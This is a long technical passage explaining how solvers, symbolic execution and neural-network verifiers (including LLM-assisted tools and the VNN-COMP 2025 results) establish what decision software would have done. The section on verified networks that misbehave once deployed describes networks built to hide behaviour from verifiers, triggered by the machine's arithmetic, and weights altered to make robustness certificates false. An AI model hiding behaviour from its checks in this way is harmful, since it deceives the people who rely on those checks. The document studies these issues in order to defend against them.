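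Gordian, the tool that works backwards from sines and cosines, keeps most of the program and replaces only the operations that solvers handle badly. In a simpler example, a program computes (a² + 6) mod 97 and continues if the result is 42 and a is greater than 20. The language model writes code that tries every a from 0 to 96 and returns the two values that give 42, which are 6 and 91. Only 91 is greater than 20. For other difficult code, the model writes a simplified substitute or, for a linked data structure, a short list of plausible shapes.

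Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 small programs, each with a branch that is deliberately hard to reach. Gordian reached 50 of these branches, while KLEE-Float, the engine inside soid, reached 21. On a mathematical library, Gordian's best run covered 90% of the lines, compared with 70% for standard KLEE and 57% for KLEE-Float. They attribute KLEE-Float's result partly to slow floating-point solving and partly to the nine-year-old version of KLEE it is based on, so some of soid's slowness may come from its engine.

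The example with 97 also shows why Gordian's failure to find an input does not prove that none exists. If the program had required a to be greater than 91, the model's code would have found no answer, although a = 103 works. In a sample of 100 attempts to write such backwards code, 45 led to an input that reached the target branch, and 22 produced code that ran but was wrong.

AutoExe, a tool built by Li and colleagues, uses a language model instead of a solver. It splits the program into paths but keeps each path as ordinary code. For example, a program might set z to x + 2 if x > y and to x × y otherwise. To check whether z always ends up greater than y, AutoExe prompts the model with the second path, written as "assume x ≤ y; z = x × y", and the question of whether z > y always holds. GPT-4 correctly answered no, because z equals y when x = 1.

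Since the path never has to become a formula, it can include network calls and linked lists, and one piece of code can represent any number of passes through a loop. Li and colleagues report that splitting the task this way makes language models more accurate, especially small ones. An investigator can check a counterexample by running it. But a model's answer that something always holds is only a judgement, and splitting the task does not make it a proof.

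Invariants are the one thing a language model can guess without weakening the proof, because a verifier can check each guess. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to propose invariants for 150 Java programs and check them against the logical conditions. OpenJML, a Java verifier, accepted the model's final invariants in 84.7% of cases. When the model also received OpenJML's error reports and could repair its invariants, the rate rose to 99.5%.

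VerIbmc, which Pirzada and colleagues built for C, calls the language model only when simpler methods fail. It first runs ESBMC on the program as it stands. Then it tries every simple comparison between the loop's variables and constants, such as x ≥ 1, and keeps those that ESBMC can prove. Only then does it ask a language model. For the loop with x and y above, the model might suggest

y = 0 ∧ (x = 1 ∨ x + y = 11).

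ESBMC rejects the suggestion because y can start with any value. VerIbmc then splits it at the "and" and has ESBMC check each half. The first half fails, but the second passes and, together with the exit condition, completes the proof.

With its best model, VerIbmc solved 431 of 499 problems, compared with 282 for CPAchecker. Fourteen of those results hold only if integers never overflow. Across all the models and settings that Pirzada and colleagues tried, 248 problems needed an invariant from a language model, while 189 needed none. All the models ran on a single local machine, so a manufacturer could use them without sending its source code to an outside company. Many of the problems are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

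Most of these problems involve a single loop over whole numbers. King and colleagues also wrote ten harder Java programs, with two to twelve loops each. The longest program had 152 lines. Their method succeeded on 62% of attempts.

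## Encoding learned models, from decision trees to neural networks

Many decision programs use a learned model to make the final decision. The difficulty of encoding the model depends mostly on its type. A small decision tree can be easier to analyse than the code that calls it, while the largest neural networks are far too big for any solver to handle.

### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring rule with a tree that refuses anyone with an income below 60, refuses anyone else with more than two late payments, and approves the rest. The tree has one path per leaf, so Π has three entries:

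(x < 60 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 60 ∧ n > 2 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 60 ∧ n ≤ 2 ∧ a = 1).

Even a tree with thousands of leaves gives a formula of manageable size. The health classifier in the soid experiments was a decision tree, which Judson and colleagues' C code traverses recursively, making one floating-point comparison at each node. The engine found only two paths because the query fixed every input except the patient's weight.

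A forest is harder. Suppose the lender uses 100 trees with 16 leaves each and approves an applicant if at least 50 trees vote for approval. An engine that runs the trees one after another can reach 16 leaves in the first tree, then 16 in the second for each of those, and so on. That makes up to 16¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10¹²⁰. A direct encoding avoids this by describing each tree separately. If vᵢ is the vote of tree i, each leaf becomes one implication:

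(the tests on the way to this leaf) → vᵢ = (the vote at this leaf).

The whole forest needs 1,600 of these, plus a line that adds up the votes and compares the total with 50.

The solver must now handle the combinations of leaves, but it can rule out most of them in bulk. If a leaf in one tree requires an income below 40 and a leaf in another requires an income above 60, no applicant reaches both, so a single learned clause excludes all 16⁹⁸ combinations that contain this pair. Forests can still be hard in the worst case, but the nearest-change searches by Karimi and colleagues show that an SMT solver can handle them in practice.

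### The rule inside the self-driving cars

The three cars in the crash experiments chose actions by Q-learning. In its simplest form, Q-learning stores estimates of future reward in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Together, the three cars' reward functions use eight yes/no facts, such as whether the car has the right of way and whether it is safe to enter the junction. A table based on those facts would have at most 256 rows, and a solver can handle a lookup in it as a short list of cases.

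Judson and colleagues list support for deep neural networks as an open research direction, so the cars' rule must have been simpler than a deep network, whether or not the cars used a table. The queries also left very few values unspecified, so the engine never had to follow more than 19 paths.

### From one ReLU unit to two

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total z through a simple function. The most common choice in verification research is the ReLU, which outputs the larger of 0 and z. Writing r for the output, the constraint for one unit is

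(z > 0 ∧ r = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ r = 0).

The unit is *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. Everything else in a ReLU network is a weighted sum, so the difficulty comes only from these two-way choices.

Take an invented network with two units that controls a car's brakes. Its input s is the car's speed above the limit in metres per second, and is negative when the car is below the limit. The units and the output are

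p = ReLU(s + 5), q = ReLU(s), o = p − q.

The output is the braking force. Suppose the car treats a negative output as an instruction to accelerate, and an investigator asks whether this can happen at any s from −10 to 10. The query adds −10 ≤ s ≤ 10 ∧ o < 0 to the constraints for the two units. There are four cases to check:

| p | q | Range of s | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 < s ≤ 10 | (s + 5) − s = 5 |
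| Active | Inactive | −5 < s ≤ 0 | s + 5, which is above 0 |
| Inactive | Active | None, since s would have to be both at most −5 and above 0 | – |
| Inactive | Inactive | −10 ≤ s ≤ −5 | 0 |

The output is never negative, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network never tells the car to accelerate.

An engine that runs the network's code symbolically may do the same case analysis. If the code computes each ReLU with an "if", the engine forks at every unit whose input could be either positive or negative. The two units here gave three feasible paths, but 300 units could give up to 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰. If the code instead computes the maximum without a branch, the engine can record it as ite(z > 0, z, 0) and stay on one path, but the solver then has to handle the same cases.

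Once we fix which units are active, only linear constraints remain, and checking those takes polynomial time. The obstacle is the number of possible activation patterns, which no known method avoids in every case. Finding the worst output over a range of inputs is NP-hard, a result from 2017. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as the reason for using approximations.

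The proof works by writing a logic puzzle as a network. Consider the clause "P or not Q or R", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 when q is 1 and p and r are 0, the only case in which the clause is false, and outputs 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, an input of zeros and ones that makes every unit output 0 solves the whole puzzle. A few more units can detect inputs between 0 and 1. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive between them. A verifier that was fast on every small ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

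### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an SMT solver designed to put off these case splits for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure that solves linear constraints but can't handle an "or". Reluplex gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows the output value to differ from what the unit would compute from the input value.

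For the braking network, simplex might first return s = −10, p = 0 and q = 1, which gives o = −1. This assignment violates the constraint for q, because ReLU(−10) is 0. Reluplex can repair it by changing q to 0, but then o is no longer negative. It can instead change s to 1, which makes q = 1 correct, but then p has to be 6 and o becomes 5. If repairs to a unit keep failing, Reluplex splits on it and checks s > 0 and s ≤ 0 separately. In a large network, many units never need a split, because either the repairs succeed or the linear constraints already determine whether the unit is active.

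The best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of just under two minutes per question.

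### Bounds first, then branches

Most of that progress came from *bound propagation*, a different way of ruling out cases. It works layer by layer, computing a range for every unit that is guaranteed to contain the unit's value. In the braking network, s + 5 lies between −5 and 15, so p lies between 0 and 15, and q lies between 0 and 10. From these ranges alone, o could be as low as 0 − 10 = −10. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the lowest p with the highest q, and no single speed produces both.

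Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Between s = −10 and s = 10, the graph of q never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so q ≤ (s + 10)/2. The graph of p never falls below (s + 5)/2. Subtracting gives

o ≥ (s + 5)/2 − (s + 10)/2 = −2.5.

This bound is much tighter than −10, but it still doesn't prove that o is never negative. *Branch and bound* splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. If s > 0, both units are active and o is exactly 5. If s ≤ 0, then q is 0 and p is at least 0, so o is at least 0. One split is therefore enough to prove that o is never negative. In a larger network, the verifier discards each part it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

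The tool that won the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, works like this. The α refers to the slopes it tunes to get the tightest bounds. We used a slope of ½ for the lower line on p; a slope of 0 would have given a bound of −10, and a slope of 1 would have given −5. The β refers to how it accounts for earlier splits when computing new bounds. These calculations are mostly multiplications of large matrices, so they run quickly on graphics processors, which do little for a traditional SMT solver.

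### What verifiers could do in 2025

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues divided the tests into 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each with its own networks and questions. A typical question is whether any small change to an image's pixels would alter its classification. Other questions are whether a network's prediction of how long an aircraft part will last moves in the right direction when a sensor reading rises, or whether a controller keeps a system safe from every starting state.

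On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95%. The share falls to 92% without the 1,080 questions about two very small networks for classifying text. NeuralSAT came second with 2,425 correct answers. The table compares the two tools on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN solved | NeuralSAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
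| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 99.1% |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | 100% | No result |
| ViT (images, transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% |

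A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard the questions about it are to answer. The largest network, VGGNet-16, had only 18 questions, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. The ViT networks are about 2,000 times smaller, but their questions allowed every pixel to change, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT benchmark, removed any that a basic method could already answer. The changes are also tiny, such as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre in a benchmark on indoor robots.

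NeuralSAT is the closest of the leading tools to the solvers described earlier. It uses DPLL(T), with a true/false variable for whether each unit is active, and learns a clause from every conflict. Its theory solver uses approximate bounds on the network, so the tool combines SMT solving with bound propagation. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on bound propagation combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not among the seven ranked tools. Z3, the solver inside soid, appeared only as a helper in the last-placed tool, which samples inputs.

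Some of the claims reported as proved in these results had not been proved. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed one benchmark of 50 claims, each with a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these false claims as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, using a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth, they marked 19 of those proofs as wrong. The next round of VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026, so the best tools may already do better than these figures suggest.

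A verifier can also explain a single classification. The method of releasing inputs one at a time to find a sufficient set still works if a network verifier replaces the SMT solver. If the verifier times out on an input, the investigator keeps that input fixed, and the resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 inputs, so at up to 100 seconds per query, the search could take about 85 hours. An investigator would probably release pixels in blocks instead.

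### Programs that call networks

A decision program that uses a network usually contains ordinary code too. Suppose the car's code applies the emergency brake when the braking network outputs more than 4. The simplest way to combine the two is to treat the network's output o as a fresh symbol, as with a call to unavailable code, and add whatever a verifier has proved about it. Since we have proved that o ≥ 0, the engine can rule out every path on which the car accelerates. A "would" proof obtained this way is valid, but an example the solver finds may be impossible for the real network. The solver could report that the car skips the emergency brake at s = 8 because o = 3, when the real network outputs 5 at that speed. Judson and colleagues likewise expect that soid would support deep networks by calling network verifiers as subroutines.

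Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, sets out the general form of such a proof. A program usually converts its data before it calls the network, for instance by scaling a distance to between −1 and 1, and converts the result back afterwards. The proof then has three parts:

1. The network has some property, stated in terms of the scaled numbers.
2. Any network with that property, together with the conversions, has a corresponding property in real units.
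3. Any component with the second property makes the whole program safe.

Her example is a self-driving car that follows another car. If the gap is closing at speed v and the car brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/2B before it stops closing. At 10 metres per second with B = 5, that is 10 metres. A network verifier checks that the network brakes at rate B or harder whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B. A theorem prover that can handle motion then shows that the cars never collide. The example is deliberately simple, since a car that followed this rule would brake no matter how far ahead the other car was.

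The middle step would have caught the units bug in the health classifier, because the tree had the right property when given a correct body mass index, but the program never supplied one. The split also lets each tool do what it is good at. Theorem provers tend to be poor at proving what a network outputs over a range of inputs. Network verifiers are built for that, but their input languages can't express general properties of whole programs.

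The parts must still be consistent with each other. In the language Vehicle, a person writes the network's specification once, and the compiler turns it into queries for Marabou and code for Agda, a language for writing proofs. The compiler can also produce a training objective that pushes the network towards satisfying the specification. This helps a manufacturer but not an investigator, who has to analyse the network that was in the car. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses Vehicle to connect network solvers with existing theorem provers more generally. CAISAR is another language that relies on network solvers.

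Another approach is to turn the rest of the program into part of the network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check both at once. Several competition benchmarks do this, and their results give some idea of the cost:

- One set of 12 questions combines a controller, the motion of the system it controls and a safety condition. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, NeuralSAT 10 and PyRAT, which came third overall, 8.
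- A benchmark on power grids adds the physical constraints of the grid, including sines and cosines, to networks with up to 680,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69 questions and the next best tool 57.
- One database program in NN4Sys uses a first network to choose which of several others to call. The benchmark's designers found this switch inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement.

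The switch in the last example is an ordinary "if", which a symbolic execution engine would handle easily.

Manginas and colleagues combine networks with rules about probabilities. In their driving example, one network estimates the probability of a red light (r) and of a car in front (c), and another chooses between braking, with probability b, and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Braking always satisfies it, and accelerating does so only if the road is clear, so the probability of compliance is

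b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

With b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The aim is to check whether this value stays above 0.5 when the image changes slightly. Manginas and colleagues prove that computing its exact range from the logical rule is NP^#P-hard, because each of the many combinations of lowest and highest values requires solving a hard counting problem. They therefore convert the rule into additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach these to the end of the two networks, and propagate approximate bounds through the combined computation. They report that this scales exponentially better than solver-based methods, and they applied it to two six-layer networks on real driving images.

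The approximation loses little precision in this example. Suppose b can fall to 0.6 while r and c can rise to 0.7 and 0.9. The true minimum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. A bound that treats accelerating as a separate quantity, with a minimum of 0.2, gives 0.606. Both values exceed 0.5. A bigger concern is that r and c are the network's estimates. If the network fails to detect a red light and sets r to 0.01, accelerating through it counts as compliance.

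### Scenarios that have no formula

Every query in the soid experiments used inputs with a plain meaning, such as a position or a turn signal. Many real systems receive camera images. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. A car needs a learned model to recognise pedestrians because no such formula is available. The investigator therefore has no φ to give the solver, so even a perfect solver would not help.

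The investigator can start the analysis after the perception stage. A query might then add a pedestrian to the list of detected objects and ask whether the car would have braked. This works for faults in how the car responds to what it detects, but it can't establish whether the car would have detected the pedestrian, and the case may depend on that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same division for system designers, in which the perception component guarantees a maximum error and the planner's proof assumes it. If the error in a distance is at most 1 metre, for example, a planner that needs a gap of 10 metres must wait until it measures 11. Someone still has to prove the guarantee about perception, which requires a definition of the images it covers.

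Most questions in the competition avoid the problem because they are limited to inputs close to a real image. The condition "no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range" is easy to write as a formula, but it covers only the same scene with slight noise, so it excludes changes such as the same pedestrian wearing a different coat.

A generative network can define a wider family of images. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a road image with a vehicle at that distance. Each of the five inputs has a simple range, so an investigator could ask about "a vehicle about 20 metres ahead in any of these surroundings". Three tools solved all 21 questions. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may leave out rain, glare or whatever caused the crash. In this benchmark, the network that estimates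 the distance was trained alongside the generator, so a proof shows that the two networks are consistent, but both could be wrong about real distances.

Text is harder still, because it isn't obvious what it would mean for one sentence to lie between two others. The safeNLP benchmark uses classifiers that recognise when a user is asking for medical advice or asking whether they are talking to a machine. Variants of each relevant sentence were produced by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. The sentence and its variants were each converted into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing those points became the scenario. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier was right throughout 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 647.

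A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every variant the designers thought of, but a user's own phrasing could fall outside the box. The verified network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

### Transformers

Transformers are the networks behind current language models. They contain ordinary layers of units, so verifying them is at least as hard as verifying networks made only of those layers. If the input length is fixed and each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable, because there are finitely many inputs. But with 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one.

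The *attention* mechanism adds difficulties because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division to turn the results into weights. Bounds quickly become loose under these operations. For example, if two quantities each lie between −1 and 1, a method that tracks only their ranges must allow for a product of −1. It must do so even if the two are always equal, when their product is a square and can't be negative.

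The transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers, each with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 claims that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not alter the classification, and no tool did better. Transformers also appear in the cGAN benchmark, where only five inputs vary and three tools solved every instance.

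The largest openly released language models have a trillion parameters or more, over ten million times as many as the ViT networks, but the result for VGGNet-16 suggests that size may not be the main obstacle. A language model runs once for every token it produces, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a question about a whole answer involves hundreds of linked copies of the network. Most systems also choose each token partly at random, while soid assumes a deterministic program. The investigator still has no formula for "a request for medical advice". For a decision made by such a model, the realistic use of a solver is to check the ordinary code around it, for instance to prove that no model output can release a payment above some limit without a person's approval.

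### Verifying an imitation

If a network is too hard to verify, one can train a decision tree or write a short program that imitates it, and verify that instead. The formula is then small and readable, but the proof applies only to the imitation. A tree that agrees with the network on 99% of test cases may still disagree in the situation under investigation, and crashes tend to happen in unusual situations.

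A proof about an imitation also tells us about the original network if someone proves a limit on how much their outputs can differ. Suppose a tree imitates the braking network by outputting 5 when the car is above the speed limit, 2.5 when it is up to 5 metres per second below, and 0 otherwise. For every s from −10 to 10, the tree's and network's outputs differ by at most 2.5. Since the tree outputs 5 at every speed above the limit, the network must output at least 2.5 there. In general, if the two outputs never differ by more than ε within the scenario and the imitation's output is at least k + ε, then the network's output is at least k.

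One competition benchmark checks this kind of bound for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A set of linear formulas approximates the network, and each question is whether the network's output in one region stays within a stated margin of that region's formula. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 questions, proving the bound in 59 cases and finding a counterexample in the other. A generative network again produces the images from four inputs, so the results cover the formulas' accuracy only on generated images.

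For a yes/no decision, the corresponding check is whether the network and the tree ever disagree within the scenario. This query includes the full encoding of the network, so imitating the network with a tree doesn't avoid the hard problem. It can still save effort when an investigator has many questions about one scenario, because if one slow check finds no disagreement, the investigator can use the tree to answer them all. If the check times out, the investigator can still use the tree to suggest questions, and can confirm any example it produces by running the real network. A lender or manufacturer can avoid the issue by using the tree to make the decisions, if it is accurate enough.

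## What must be true for the solver's answer to hold

Judson and colleagues prove that soid's queries give the right answers if Π exactly represents what the program does, and if the log and the code match what happened on the road. An investigator has to establish both conditions separately. A fault in the log, the copy of the code, the compiler, the processor, the symbolic execution engine or the solver can produce a convincing proof of something false.

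### The log

The investigator takes the actual situation F from the log, so an error in the log changes the question the solver answers. Rounding is the simplest such error. Suppose the car stored the other car's position as a 32-bit number but logged it to three decimals, as 1.376. About 8,400 32-bit numbers round to 1.376, and the program might move at some of them and wait at others. The investigator can replace the equation for the position with the range 1.3755 to 1.3765 and ask whether the program would have moved at every position in that range.

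A log may also leave out a value that the program stored earlier, or record a sensor reading that arrived just after the decision. The factual query can catch some of these errors. If the program's decision on the logged inputs differs from the logged decision, either the log or the code is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because many different inputs lead to the same decision.

The program's owner usually keeps the log, and may also be the defendant. Judson and colleagues suggest accountable logging as a safeguard. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the car regularly sends its latest hash to someone else, the owner can't rewrite the record unnoticed. Hashing doesn't help if the software wrote a false entry.

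### The code that ran

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with a "defeat device". The cars' software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had tested the real software and measured the cars' emissions correctly, but only under conditions that the software recognised.

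An investigator who has the code is in a much better position than a tester, who would have to guess what triggers a defeat device. In the code, the device is a branch that depends on the inputs. If the steering angle is left open, the symbolic execution engine forks wherever the code checks it. The investigator can then ask whether any steering angle would have reduced the pollution controls with everything else unchanged. But if the scenario copies the laboratory conditions, with the wheel held straight, the solver would not find the device either.

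The solver's answers apply to the car only if the program the owner hands over is the one the car runs. To ensure this, the examiner can copy the software from the vehicle, or compile the supplied source code and check that the result matches the installed file bit for bit. The comparison works only if the build process always produces the same file from the same source. It must also cover the learned model, since new weights can change a decision even if the code stays the same. Judson and colleagues also mention verifiable computation, in which a machine produces a proof that a particular program gave a particular output.

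### Randomness and the order of additions

Soid assumes a deterministic program. If a program draws random numbers, the investigator can treat each draw as an open input. A "would" proof then covers every possible draw, but a successful "might" query doesn't show how likely the outcome was. To reproduce the actual decision, the investigator also needs the numbers the program drew, so the log has to include them.

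A program can give different outputs on the same input even if it draws no random numbers. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, which may finish in a different order each time. *TAO* (2025) lists this among the causes of varying outputs in deployed neural networks, and notes that systems that remove the variation are slower and take engineering effort. A formula in QF_FPBV fixes one order, so a proof about the formula may not hold for a run that used a different order.

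### The compiler and the processor

KLEE analyses LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form that the compiler later turns into machine code. If the compiler makes a mistake in that last stage, the car runs code that behaves differently from the bitcode KLEE analysed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls silent errors of this kind particularly insidious, because neither code review nor verification of the source reveals them. Engines that analyse the finished machine code, such as FuzzBALL, don't depend on the compiler being correct.

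Compilers contain bugs. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, spent six months feeding automatically generated inputs to 27 programs and found 13 new bugs in the C compilers GCC and Clang. The GCC bug they show makes the compiler crash. This is much less dangerous to an investigator than a bug that makes the compiler produce wrong code, because a crash leaves no compiled program to misjudge.

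Processors also differ in how they round. In the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, Kaulen and colleagues found that this made some counterexamples break a claim on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counted only if it broke the claim on the organisers' own machine. In the other, it also counted if it missed by up to a millionth.

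| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

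Wrong answers here include claiming a counterexample without providing a valid one. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so accepting one tool's counterexample could heavily penalize another tool that had reported a proof. Even so, only NNV and nnenum changed places. The tolerance is reasonable for scoring a contest, but an investigator wants to know what one particular car did. The better check is to rerun the example on the car's type of processor with the same software libraries.

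### Verified networks that misbehave once deployed

Network verifiers usually prove claims about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behaved normally in one computing environment and misbehaved in another with a different precision or order of operations. The machine's arithmetic triggers the misbehaviour, much as sensor readings trigger a car's defeat device. They tested eight verifiers, including one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, and every one missed some of the hidden behaviour. Szász and colleagues also prove that a standard way of computing bounds is safe if the deployed network is deterministic and the verifier copies its precision and order of operations exactly.

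Somebody built those networks to deceive, so they don't show how much rounding matters in networks nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a formally verified certifier. The certifier calculates the chosen class's lead in score over each other class. It then multiplies ε, the size of the allowed change to the image, by L, a limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is 2, L is 4 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.2, so the classification can't change.

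For three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, values too small to matter. A search at the usual values of ε found none. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors while leaving the networks' accuracy almost unchanged. At least 24 of 9,549 certificates for images of handwritten digits were now false, as were at least 7.9% of those for a set of small photographs. Rounding therefore looks like a serious risk only if the network's owner is dishonest.

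Murray fixes this by requiring a larger lead, with enough room for the worst rounding error anywhere within ε. The new check rejects every certificate the search had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. A computer has checked the mathematics behind it, but the program that runs it is separate and unverified.

When engineers move a network to a small device, they often store its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that guarantees proved on a server can fail after such a move. An investigator should therefore analyse the reduced network that was in the car. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the standard file formats for exchanging networks leave out details that matter here, so the few studies that verify implementations usually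 work from C code. Soid has the same advantage because it also starts from the code.

### The symbolic execution engine

In *Automatic Testing of Symbolic Execution Engines via Program Generation and Differential Testing* (2017), Kapus and Cadar compared three symbolic execution engines with native runs, in which the program runs directly on the processor. They generated random C programs, about 1,600 lines long on average, that print a single number summarising their final state. One simple test is to run such a program in the engine with no symbolic values and check that it prints the same number as the native run.

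To test the symbolic part, they made variables symbolic but left each only one possible value. For example, if the original program sets x to 5, the modified version exits if x < 5 or x > 5. The engine should then follow the same path as the native run, but it must collect and solve constraints to do so. In a further test, they left the inputs unconstrained, let the engine generate an input for each path, and checked that a native run on that input called the same functions in the same order.

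Kapus and Cadar found 20 bugs in KLEE, CREST and FuzzBALL. Some involved basic operations such as division, remainders and conversion between number types. Developers had already fixed or confirmed most of the serious ones, but KLEE-Float builds on a version of KLEE from about that time and may lack later fixes. The random programs used integers, arrays, structures and pointers, so the study is weak evidence about floating-point code. Test programs can have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that a similar campaign led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and that Frama-C also exposed errors in the program generator.

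An investigator can use the same method to check Π. For each path in Π, the solver supplies an input, and running the program natively on that input shows whether it makes the decision that Π gives. The most complex crash queries would need only 19 runs. These runs can reveal a path with the wrong output, but finding a missing path requires the separate coverage query described earlier.

### The solver

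*Once4All* (2025) reports running about ten million generated formulas through Z3 and cvc5. When the two solvers disagreed, its tool checked the satisfying assignment from one against the formula to see which was wrong. Developers confirmed 43 of the 45 bugs reported. Thirty-five of the 45 were crashes. In another six, the solver correctly answered "satisfiable" but gave values that don't satisfy the formula. The other four, three of them in Z3, made a solver give the wrong verdict. Three of the Z3 bugs had existed for more than six years.

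Maltsis and Winterer found another 39 new bugs in the same two solvers, of which developers confirmed 37. One formula amounts to asking for whole numbers a and b with

12 = b × (a / 0.57936).

Z3 returned "satisfiable" for a formula that requires the product of two whole numbers, a and b, to be 6.95232, which is impossible. The formula mixes integers, real numbers and a cosine, so it is very unlike anything soid would produce.

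Wrong answers from solvers are evidently rare, and many of the formulas used to test solvers are deliberately unusual. Running the program on the values the solver returns exposes a false "satisfiable", but a false "unsatisfiable" gives no values to run and looks the same as a correct one. Sending the query to a second solver helps, unless both have the same bug.

### Proofs that a small program can check

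A stronger safeguard is a *proof certificate*, a record of the solver's reasoning that another program can check step by step. For the first conflict in the loan example, a certificate could list the three inequalities that add up to 0 ≥ 30, and the checker would only have to add them. For true/false formulas, a step might derive Q from P ∨ Q and ¬P ∨ Q. The proof is complete once the steps produce both a statement and its negation. The checker never has to search, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

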